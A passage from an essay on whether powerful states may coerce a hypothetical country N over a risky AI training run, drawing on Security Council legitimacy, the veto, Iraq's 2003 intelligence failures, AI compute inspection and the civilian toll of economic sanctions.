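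Political scientists have mostly asked instead why powerful states bother with the Council at all. In "Coercion through IOs" (2006), Alexander Thompson argues that its approval carries information. Because the members have different interests, foreign leaders can infer from their approval that the enforcer's aims are limited, and foreign publics can infer that the policy is probably reasonable, which makes it easier for their governments to help. This signal doesn't make the attack any more justified than it already was, whether it tells the public in N's neighbours something true about the attack or misleads them because the two powers bought the votes.

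Erik Voeten doubts that governments see the Council as a court or a moral authority. In "The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force" (2005), he describes the Council's authority as a pact among elites that marks how far a superpower may go before the others resist. Such a pact has some moral value, because it reduces the superpower's ability to interfere at will. But N is not a party to it. The pact also relies on strong states to check one another, so it restrains them least when the two strongest agree, as they would here.

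Ian Hurd's *After Anarchy* (2007) explains the Council's power by arguing that states obey it, or at least want its approval, because they and others think it ought to be obeyed. Hurd's example of how this can fail is Libya, which the Council put under sanctions in 1992 after the Lockerbie bombing. Libya spent years persuading other governments that Washington and London were misusing the Council, and in 1998 African states announced that they would stop observing some of the sanctions. Britain and the United States soon accepted a compromise on where to try the suspects. David Caron's "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council" (1993) had earlier studied the same kind of belief and traced complaints about the Council to the dominance of a few members and to the veto.

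Both writers describe legitimacy in the sociological sense. If many people believed that the Council may legitimately bomb N, the attack would be easier to carry out and perhaps less likely to start a wider war, which counts in judging proportionality, but the belief's popularity would not be evidence that it is true.

Authorization carries moral weight because N promised earlier to obey the Council, and because it reflects the judgement of states that could have refused. An embargo or an inspection could be legitimate largely on that basis. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, because N's promise to obey the Council did not include its technicians' consent to be killed.

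### Whom the veto protects

The veto damages both of these sources of legitimacy. N accepted an arrangement that lets five states block Council action against themselves. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members voted for it. The Council could therefore order N to halt a run, but it could not order an American or Chinese company to halt one a hundred times larger if that company's government objected.

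A permanent member can also veto a worthwhile measure for largely unrelated reasons. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of a small UN force helping to keep the peace in Macedonia. China said the force had done its job, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a few weeks earlier, and most observers thought the veto was retaliation. N's ally could use its veto to protect a reckless project in the same way.

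The veto doesn't stop every injustice, since a bad measure can pass if no permanent member objects strongly enough to block it. In 1991 the Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia. When Bosnia became independent and war broke out there, the embargo left its government badly outgunned by Bosnian Serb forces, who had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. Caron pointed out that a permanent member can also use its veto to keep an old measure in force. If the Council imposed an open-ended embargo on N, either founder of the coalition could prevent the Council from ever lifting it, even if the other 14 members had concluded that N was harmless. An end date in the original resolution would solve this, because continuing the embargo would then need a new vote.

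The main defence of the veto is that it keeps the UN from going to war with a great power. The founders had watched the League of Nations fail without the United States, and they knew that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would join a body that could send armies against them. When delegates of smaller states attacked the veto at San Francisco in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what defeating the veto would do.

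Korea gives this defence some support. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because China's seat still belonged to the government that had fled to Taiwan. Without a Soviet veto, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. By that winter, troops under the UN flag were fighting the army of communist China. The veto is meant to prevent this kind of conflict, though its absence may not have caused the wider war, since the United States would probably have fought in Korea anyway.

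For N, the defence works well in one case, where Russia has promised to defend N and vetoes a strike. That veto would be a warning about escalation, and the powers should take it seriously even if they think Russia's reasons are bad. On the earlier figures, even a 1% chance of nuclear war made a strike much harder to justify. But nobody would start a nuclear war to keep inspectors out of N, or out of a laboratory in California, so although the defence justifies a veto over force, it gives very little support to a veto over inspections.

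### Kosovo

If the Council refuses to act, the powers may act without it and claim they were right anyway. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO did not seek the Council's authorization, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. An independent commission led by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the campaign had been "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomatic options had been exhausted and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

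The commission used "legitimate" to mean that this particular use of force was justified. It did not suggest that NATO had a right to rule, so the powers could at most use its verdict to defend a single strike on N. The campaign also had a mixed record. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, and the expulsions grew far worse after the bombing started.

N's case is harder to defend than Kosovo in one respect. In Kosovo the killing had already begun and journalists could photograph it, whereas the danger from N's run is only estimated, and informed people dispute the estimates. If the powers could declare the Council's refusal unreasonable whenever they were alarmed enough, they would again be judges in their own case.

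Kosovo does suggest a way to tell an unreasonable veto from a reasonable refusal. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to condemn it and lost by 12 votes to 3. Seven of the 12 were not members of NATO. The vote was some evidence that states without a stake in the campaign could accept it, though it did not authorize the bombing. If 14 members voted to stop N's run and a single veto blocked them, the powers would have a far better moral case than if they had found only six votes, although both attempts would fail legally. When the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution on Iraq in 2003, they were short of votes and also faced a veto.

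### Ways round a veto

The General Assembly devised one remedy for the veto during the Korean War. Its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 lets it take up a matter when a veto has stopped the Council from acting. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the request. The Assembly used the procedure in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed calls for a ceasefire at Suez, and sent the first large UN peacekeeping force. In March 2022, an emergency session voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

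Such a session would be quick enough for N's two-month run and would give N a vote equal to China's. Its resolutions are only recommendations, though, and Article 18 of the Charter requires those on peace and security to win two-thirds of the votes cast. The 1950 text also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. N's run would at most be a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could recommend an embargo under this procedure but not an attack. That limit seems roughly right for a danger nobody can yet observe.

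A gentler remedy dates from April 2022, when Liechtenstein persuaded the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first but need not explain itself, and the debate cannot overturn the veto. It would still be useful to N and to its critics, because a government that had blocked inspectors without a reason would have to admit that publicly or stay silent.

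Other proposals would change how the veto is used or who sits on the Council. Since 2015 more than 100 governments have supported a French and Mexican proposal that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A similar promise could cover inspections of dangerous AI projects, though the members would have to agree in advance on which projects count. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and two for Africa, and in 2024 the United States backed two African seats without a veto. Adding seats would require amending the UN Charter, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, must ratify any amendment. The Council's size last changed in 1965, when it grew from 11 members to 15. China, Russia and the United States committed in November 2026 to reforming the UN, but the text Xinhua published includes no details of how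 they would do it.

Adding seats to the Council would make it more representative, but giving the new members vetoes would make it less able to act. Suppose the United States and China support a justified measure, and every other permanent member has an independent 10% chance of vetoing it for a selfish reason. The measure has a 73% chance of avoiding a veto if there are three other permanent members, but only a 39% chance if there are nine. New permanent members without a veto would avoid this problem but create another class of unequal states.

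### What the Council had done about AI by December 2026

The Council has talked about AI much more than it has acted. Britain convened the first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, the United States held another in December 2024, and South Korea arranged the first open debate in September 2025. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. In that period the Council agreed on one text on technology as a subject in its own right, an October 2024 statement promising to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

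In September 2026 the Council issued a non-binding press statement calling for a system to counter terrorists' use of AI and other new technologies, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*. On 19 October it adopted Resolution 2832, on protecting children in armed conflict from abuses that digital technologies make easier. WAM's *UN Security Council urges action against digital abuses targeting children in conflicts* (2026) reports a unanimous vote, but the United States, Russia and China all expressed reservations afterwards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يصدر قراراً لمواجهة العنف الرقمي ضد الأطفال في النزاعات المسلحة*. Since they had reservations even about a resolution against abuses such as recruiting children through video games, they are unlikely to agree quickly on who may train a large model.

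The Council came closest to addressing the dangers that worry the coalition's supporters on 23 September, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to it. Yoshua Bengio told members they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Britain's foreign secretary called for rigorous testing and more access to what companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace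 of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

So the first obstacle to a resolution against N would be one of the two states that are supposed to propose it. Russia might be the second, because it has questioned whether AI as a general theme falls within the Council's mandate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that the permanent members don't agree enough to create even a new subsidiary body on AI, and that nobody has worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. Governments are cautious about citing that article even after real attacks. Security Council Report found that few of their letters to the Council complaining about cyber operations mention it.

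The powers could not count on the General Assembly either. At a Council debate that Latvia arranged on 24 November, India warned against technology denial, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). At about the same time, an Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution that calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes letting a few states and companies monopolise it. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the vote as 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. Some states may have voted simply to side with Russia or against it. But if those 79 states opposed a chip embargo on N, the other 99 could not reach a two-thirds majority even if they all voted for it.

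## Acting on contested intelligence: Iraq in 2003 and later cases

Most governments that had to vote on N's run would depend on evidence that the enforcing powers supplied. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq mainly by claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have. Official inquiries have since explained how the two governments came to believe the weapons existed. Governments that suspected Iraq were wrong even though they had far more reason to suspect it than they would have to suspect N, which is a democracy. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had invaded two of its neighbours and used chemical weapons.

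### Resolution 1441 and the American estimate

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors destroyed a great deal before they left in 1998. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm (text in United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Iraq had to declare all its programmes within 30 days and let inspectors enter any site and question anyone in private. If it made false statements and failed to cooperate, it would commit a further breach, which the Council would meet to assess.

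The members did not agree on what would happen next. France said the resolution had removed any automatic use of force. The United States said it did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. The Iraq Inquiry, which the British government set up in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot, found that the negotiators had been deliberately ambiguous about what would count as a breach. A unanimous vote against N could hide the same kind of disagreement.

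In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the government. Its *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and predicted that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They also admitted that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of these programmes. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The bureau also called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

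The White House did not release excerpts of the classified estimate, including the bureau's dissent, until July 2003. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the October 2002 public version left out.

The estimate also gave a reason not to invade even if Iraq had the weapons. In its assessment, Iraq was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States but would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, reports a similar warning to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that an invasion might put Iraq's weapons into terrorists' hands. So even with proof of the weapons, the governments would have needed good reason to think that war would reduce the danger.

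### What the inspectors found before the war

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led the UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covered nuclear weapons. By late January, Iraq had given Blix's team access to every site it had asked to see, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). ElBaradei's inspectors had carried out 139 inspections, and he asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003).

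On 5 February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", according to ReliefWeb's *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*. Nine days later, Blix reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* adds that he still wanted credible evidence from Iraq that the suspected weapons did not exist.

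Blix (2003) gave the Council a mixed account on 7 March in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. His inspectors had found no mobile laboratories for biological weapons and no underground factories, and Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But it had produced few new documents, and only 10 of the 38 people his team had asked for private interviews had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He thought the remaining work would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

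ElBaradei was more definite, and said he had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, according to the United Nations. The Independent reported his finding that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were "not authentic" and that the aluminium tubes did not suit a centrifuge programme. The IAEA had rejected two important pieces of evidence less than two weeks before the invasion.

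The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Chilcot says it was clear by 12 March that they could not get a majority, because most members did not believe that peaceful options had run out. Blair's government blamed France and claimed to be upholding the Council's authority, but Chilcot concluded that without a majority it was undermining it. The invasion began on 20 March.

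### Error, overstatement and motivated reading

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991 and no stockpiles of biological weapons. It did find that Saddam intended to preserve the ability to restart his programmes. Blair later cited this intention to defend the war, but the Iraq Inquiry points out that he had not given this explanation before the invasion.

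Some of the mistake in 2002 was honest error that careful people could have made. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* does not blame the intelligence agencies for suspecting Iraq. In 1990 they had underestimated Iraq, thinking it unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his later decisions to stop work and destroy stocks.

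A second failure was overstated certainty. Chilcot found that the British government had presented its judgements "with a certainty that was not justified". British intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical or biological weapons, and the officials responsible should have told Blair so. The American estimate described a key informant as "credible". This apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a president or a voter would naturally have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

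Motivated reading is harder to prove. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though it had no authority to investigate how politicians used them. But the analysts interpreted nearly everything as evidence of guilt. They treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. In one memorandum, the CIA argued that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors indicated that mobile laboratories were well hidden. The Iraq Inquiry found that British officials had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. After the surprise of 1991, analysts may have been more afraid of missing a weapon than of reporting one that didn't exist.

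The memorandum's reasoning is mistaken whatever the facts. If finding a laboratory would have been evidence for the programme, finding none must have been at least slight evidence against it. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons and thought a long search would find them 70% of the time if they existed. After an unsuccessful search, she should have been about 73% sure. She could still have reasonably suspected that Iraq had the weapons, but she could not have reasonably claimed to know it.

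The politicians' timetable made new evidence even less useful. According to the Chilcot report, Bush decided in December 2002 that inspections would not achieve the desired result, and at the end of January 2003 Blair accepted a mid-March date for war. Neither the clean inspections nor the discovery that documents had been forged changed that date.

### What a warning sign proves

The same reasoning applies to a suspected data centre in N. Suppose 10% of similar sites are breaking the training limit, and a warning sign, such as an informant's report of a large training run, appears at 80% of the sites that break the limit and at 20% of those that don't. Among 100 sites, 8 of the 10 violators and 18 of the 90 others would show the sign. The chance that a site with the sign is breaking the limit is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%.

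A second report helps only if its source is independent of the first. The table also includes two other events that could follow the first report, a refusal to admit inspectors and an inspection. Its figures are based on the assumptions that violators refuse inspectors twice as often as other states and that inspectors who get in detect 80% of violations.

| Evidence | Chance that the site is breaking the limit |
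|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One report | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 64% |
| Two reports from the same source | about 31% |
| One report, then N refuses inspectors | 47% |
| One report, then inspectors find nothing | 8% |

The agencies made this sourcing mistake with an informant codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the WMD Commission, he supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and two other sources supplied one each. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, although nearly all the evidence came from him. American intelligence received his reports through a foreign service that would not let it question him directly. Another foreign service was also receiving his reports, so even agreement between allied governments was not independent confirmation.

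In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noticed that images of a site Curveball had described showed a wall across the route he said the laboratories took. American analysts speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, but Curveball had invented his story. American officials learned that another defector was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and months later his claims about the laboratories entered the estimate and Powell's speech.

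### How much proof coercion needs

Courts require more proof to imprison someone than to search their house, because a mistaken search does less harm and can uncover the truth. Coercion between states should follow the same principle. One report, which puts the probability of guilt at 31%, is enough to justify asking N to admit inspectors and perhaps delaying a shipment of chips, but it is far from enough to justify an attack. If the powers attacked every site in the example that had one report against it, they would hit 18 innocent sites and only 8 guilty ones. Even with two independent reports, more than a third of the sites they hit would be innocent.

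The enforcing powers might answer that the stakes are too high to wait for proof. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US vice president Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. But treating a 1% chance as certain exaggerates the expected harm a hundredfold. The size of a possible disaster is a good reason to spend money on investigating, but it is not evidence of what is happening at a particular site.

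In N's case, the powers have to establish both that the training run breaks the limit and that such a run is dangerous. Given one report and their own estimate that such a run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that this site would cause one is about 0.3%. Nobody can prove the 1% estimate, so demanding certainty about it would be unreasonable. But inspectors can find out whether N is training a model above the limit, and the powers should be practically certain that it is before they attack.

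### Who has to prove it

Resolution 1441 put much of the burden on Iraq to explain what had become of its old weapons. Iraq knew more about them than anyone else, had hidden programmes before, and had agreed in the 1991 ceasefire to disclose them. But it had destroyed many weapons that year without inspectors present and could not produce records to prove it. Its denials then counted against it, and an innocent state in that position has no good way to defend itself.

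A fairer rule would separate a duty to open sites from a duty to prove innocence. Because N's run endangers other people, N owes them a chance to inspect it. If N refuses, the powers may put some pressure on it to admit inspectors. Beyond that, the burden of proof should return to the powers. Ganesh's comparison with libel, which would make N prove that its run is safe, is reasonable as long as the powers don't treat every gap in N's proof as evidence of guilt.

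A refusal is some evidence of a violation, but innocent states also have secrets. N might fear that American inspectors would copy its model or see its patients' records. That fear would have some basis, since the United States used UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to gather intelligence for itself. In the table, a refusal raises the chance of a violation only to 47%, so N would still be slightly more likely innocent than guilty.

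### Good faith and the cost of being wrong

After Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported, Blair (2016) said in *Transcript* that he had decided "in good faith on the information I had at the time". If so, he did not lie about what he believed, but his sincerity does not show that he took enough care. A driver who sincerely believes the road is clear is still to blame if he didn't look. A government about to start a war has a duty to look for evidence that it is wrong, and the Inquiry concluded that British intelligence should have formally reassessed its judgements by the time of Blix's report of 7 March at the latest.

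Individuals may have better excuses than their governments. Blair's senior intelligence adviser was still telling him on 17 March that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Powell had tried to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the growing doubts over Curveball. This counts in Powell's favour, but a government isn't excused because one of its departments failed to inform another.

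In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair accepted responsibility for the decision "without exception or excuse". By then he had been out of office for nine years, and no legal penalty followed. Chilcot estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009 as a result of the invasion and its aftermath. Iraqis had no international body from which to claim compensation. By contrast, Iraq paid over $52 billion to victims of its invasion of Kuwait, through a commission that the Security Council created.

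If the powers destroy a data centre in N that was not breaking the limit, they should pay for the damage and compensate the families of the dead, even if their mistake was reasonable. N's people should not have to bear the losses from someone else's mistake. Buchanan and Keohane's contract for preventive force could guarantee this compensation separately from any penalties, as long as the powers deposited the money before acting.

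### Syria and Iran

Intelligence can also be right. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the building. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme. President Bush later wrote that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies were prepared to say it was a weapons programme. He seems to have learned from Iraq to check exactly what the evidence showed.

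The dispute over the June 2025 attacks on Iran was mainly about what Iran intended to do with uranium that everyone knew it had. Before the attacks, the IAEA had reported that Iran held over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and its prime minister claimed that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months. But the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

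American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and President Trump said they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. According to an early American military assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's programme by months, while the director of the CIA said the delay was years. The strikes slowed Iran's enrichment, but they also made independent checking very difficult, because Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium.

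On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a much larger war. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. In March his director of national intelligence told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made no effort since the previous June to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium. Grossi said the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, though he was seriously concerned about its stockpile and its refusal to give inspectors full access.

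A stockpile the size of Iran's may be dangerous even if nobody has decided to build a bomb, so these statements don't show that Iran was harmless. But a government that attacks because of a stockpile should give that as its reason, so that others can judge whether inspections or an agreement would have been enough. Likewise, if the powers attacked N for having many chips, they should say so.

### What inspectors could settle about AI

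In one way, AI is easier to inspect than biological weapons. A laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with ordinary equipment, but a large training run needs many specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose locating chips by combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors could also use a count of the chips to estimate how much training N could do. If 1,000 chips would finish N's run in two months, 100 would need about twenty months. Finding the chips might still be hard without access to N's buildings, because 1,000 of them use no more electricity than a large hospital.

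The chips' purpose is less obvious, because they could train a forbidden model or run an existing one for N's hospitals. Assuming that N is training a forbidden model because its chips could do so would repeat the mistake about the aluminium tubes, and the draft agreement's presumption about unauthorised runs comes close to this. It would be much better to have monitors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, as Scher and colleagues propose.

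Inspectors would find the danger itself hardest to assess, because they can't tell from the size of a training run what the model can do. They could test whether N's unfinished model can break into computers or help someone make a virus. Finding that it can would give the powers strong evidence. Finding that it can't would help N's case, but less, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may behave differently once in use. Inspectors could also establish whether the model can reach the internet and whether N can shut it down. The estimates of 1% and 0.001% might move closer together if both sides had been guessing about such facts.

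Who employs the inspectors also matters. The IAEA was right about the tubes and the Niger documents when American agencies were wrong. But in the 1980s it had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need to be independent of the governments that might attack and free to choose where they look. The draft agreement would give American and Chinese inspectors the power to approve training runs. A team that included experts from other countries and reported to every government at the same time would be harder for either N or the powers to dismiss.

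Pressure can help inspectors get in. Blix thought that strong outside pressure might well explain why Iraq gave his team such prompt access. But military pressure is hard to maintain. The Iraq Inquiry found that Britain would have struggled to sustain its invasion force if combat had been delayed until the autumn of 2003, while Blix was asking for months more to inspect. Governments that threaten force to get inspectors in should be able to wait for the inspectors' results.

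N's run would finish in two months, which creates its own deadline. The powers could remove that deadline by asking N to pause the run while inspectors worked. At 2025 rental prices, leaving 1,000 chips idle for three weeks would cost about $1 million, which the powers could easily pay. If N accepted, it would lose very little. If it refused even a paid pause, the powers would have a better reason to suspect it and to stop selling it chips, but they would still not know that its model was dangerous.

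## Economic sanctions and their civilian costs

Whether sanctions are a humane alternative to force depends heavily on which kind the powers choose. Refusing to sell chips to a country seems mild compared with bombing its data centre, but cutting the whole country off from trade may kill far more people than the bombing would.

The narrowest sanction is a refusal to sell a dangerous input. Since 1985, the governments of the Australia Group have coordinated export controls on chemicals used to make poison gas. Targeted sanctions restrict particular firms and officials, usually by freezing their assets or denying them visas. A general embargo stops most trade with a country, so it affects everyone who lives there.

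Targeted sanctions can still hit the wrong person. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 for that reason, but the UN kept him on its list until 2012. If the powers froze the savings of N's chief engineer, they would owe her a hearing.

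### Withholding and depriving

The powers may say that the chips are theirs and that refusing to sell to a country does not wrong it. On Valentini's account, an export ban still coerces N and so needs justification, but that leaves open how strong the justification must be.

The answer depends partly on whose goods the government controls. A government that keeps its own supercomputers to itself needs little justification. If it forbids NVIDIA to sell chips, it overrides the company's choice as well as N's. If it forbids a Malaysian firm to rent out chips the firm has already paid for, it cannot plausibly claim to be withholding its own property. Cécile Fabre defends such restrictions in *Economic Statecraft* (2018). She thinks people have a right to trade across borders, but not when the trade helps someone violate other people's basic rights. This defence applies to chips that would go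 into a dangerous run, but not to the chips in N's washing machines.

The loss to civilians matters more than who owned the withheld goods. Nozick, who defended strong property rights, held that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for water. A customer refused by one of a town's twenty bakers can buy bread elsewhere, but he goes hungry if two bakers control all the bread and both refuse him. Since about 90% of leading AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States and China, a joint refusal by them would be much closer to the second case. Their control of the supply makes an embargo more likely to work and also makes them more responsible for what N's people go without. They could meet much of that responsibility by supplying the medical services that run on the chips while refusing N the chips themselves.

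Even withdrawing aid can kill people who have come to rely on it. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 cases in which donors cut aid to poor and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2019. The cuts averaged $213 million a year, and deaths among children under five rose by an average of 3.6% and maternal deaths by 6.4%. The donors were free to spend their money elsewhere, but they still had reason to give notice, just as a doctor who may decline a patient may not leave in the middle of the operation.

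### What sanctions do to death rates

Researchers can't impose sanctions at random to measure their effect on deaths, so they have to compare countries that governments chose to sanction with countries they didn't. Until recently, few tried hard to make that comparison fair. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) reports that only one of the 31 core studies it reviewed used methods that try to imitate an experiment with existing data.

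Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) made a much more serious attempt in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in The Lancet Global Health. They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, reweighting the data so that countries without sanctions resembled those with them, and adjusting for income, schooling, democracy, war and other factors. They checked whether deaths rose only after sanctions began. They also looked for something that makes sanctions more likely without itself affecting health, and chose how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States and Europe.

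By one estimate, unilateral sanctions, meaning those that the United States or the EU imposed without the UN, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). That is about 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and several times the number of people who died in battle. Children under five made up 51% of the deaths from all sanctions since 1970. The effect also grew with time, with economic sanctions raising infant mortality by about 6% in their first three years and by about 10% after seven.

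Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of UN sanctions at any age, but they warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large harmful effect. The study therefore does not show that a Security Council vote makes an embargo safe. In an earlier study, "Sanctioned to Death?" (2021), Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found that UN sanctions shortened lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by less than half a year. A later review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, still repeats the UN figure.

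The exact death toll is open to doubt. Governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, and statistical adjustments cannot fully account for the effects of a coup or a collapsing currency. Countries that vote against Washington may also share economic policies that harm health, in which case their voting records would not isolate the effect of sanctions, as the method requires. Most of the results held when the researchers controlled for trade and economic policy, but such controls are crude. The study also relies partly on UN estimates based on occasional surveys, which make it harder to tell in which year deaths rose.

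Evidence from single countries is hard to interpret too. In Cuba, infant mortality has risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births in recent years, and *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) connects this with American sanctions. But those sanctions began in 1962, and Cuba had unusually low child mortality for much of the time since. Tighter sanctions may well have contributed to the recent rise, but the mere existence of sanctions can't explain it.

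The weaknesses in the study's method make the half-million figure uncertain, but zero would still be a poor estimate. Several methods with different weaknesses found effects in the same direction, and the causes are easy to understand, since a country that can't sell its exports has less money for medicine and clean water.

### Child deaths in Iraq

The best-known figures about sanctions turned out to be false. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council imposed a general embargo on a country that imported about 70% of its food. In 1999 the UN children's agency, Unicef, and the Iraqi government surveyed 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq. The results suggested that child mortality there had more than doubled in a decade. Unicef's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

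Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared that 1999 survey with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. Women in the later surveys reported the children they had borne, so the data also covered the 1990s. These surveys showed only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991 and a rate of around 40 deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1990s, compared with 131 in an analysis of the 1999 data. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government, which supplied the interviewers, had rigged the 1999 results to get the embargo lifted.

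In *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, the Geneva International Centre for Justice, an advocacy group, attacks the finding. Women do sometimes leave dead children out when they answer such surveys, and the organisers of the 2004 survey were worried enough to interview every household again. But it is hard to see how such omissions could hide most of a doubling in all three surveys.

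The absence of a huge rise in child mortality also doesn't prove the embargo was harmless. Child mortality was falling in neighbouring countries, and it might have fallen faster in Iraq without sanctions. Nobody can say how much of the lost progress was due to the embargo, because Iraq had also suffered two wars, heavy bombing and Saddam Hussein's rule.

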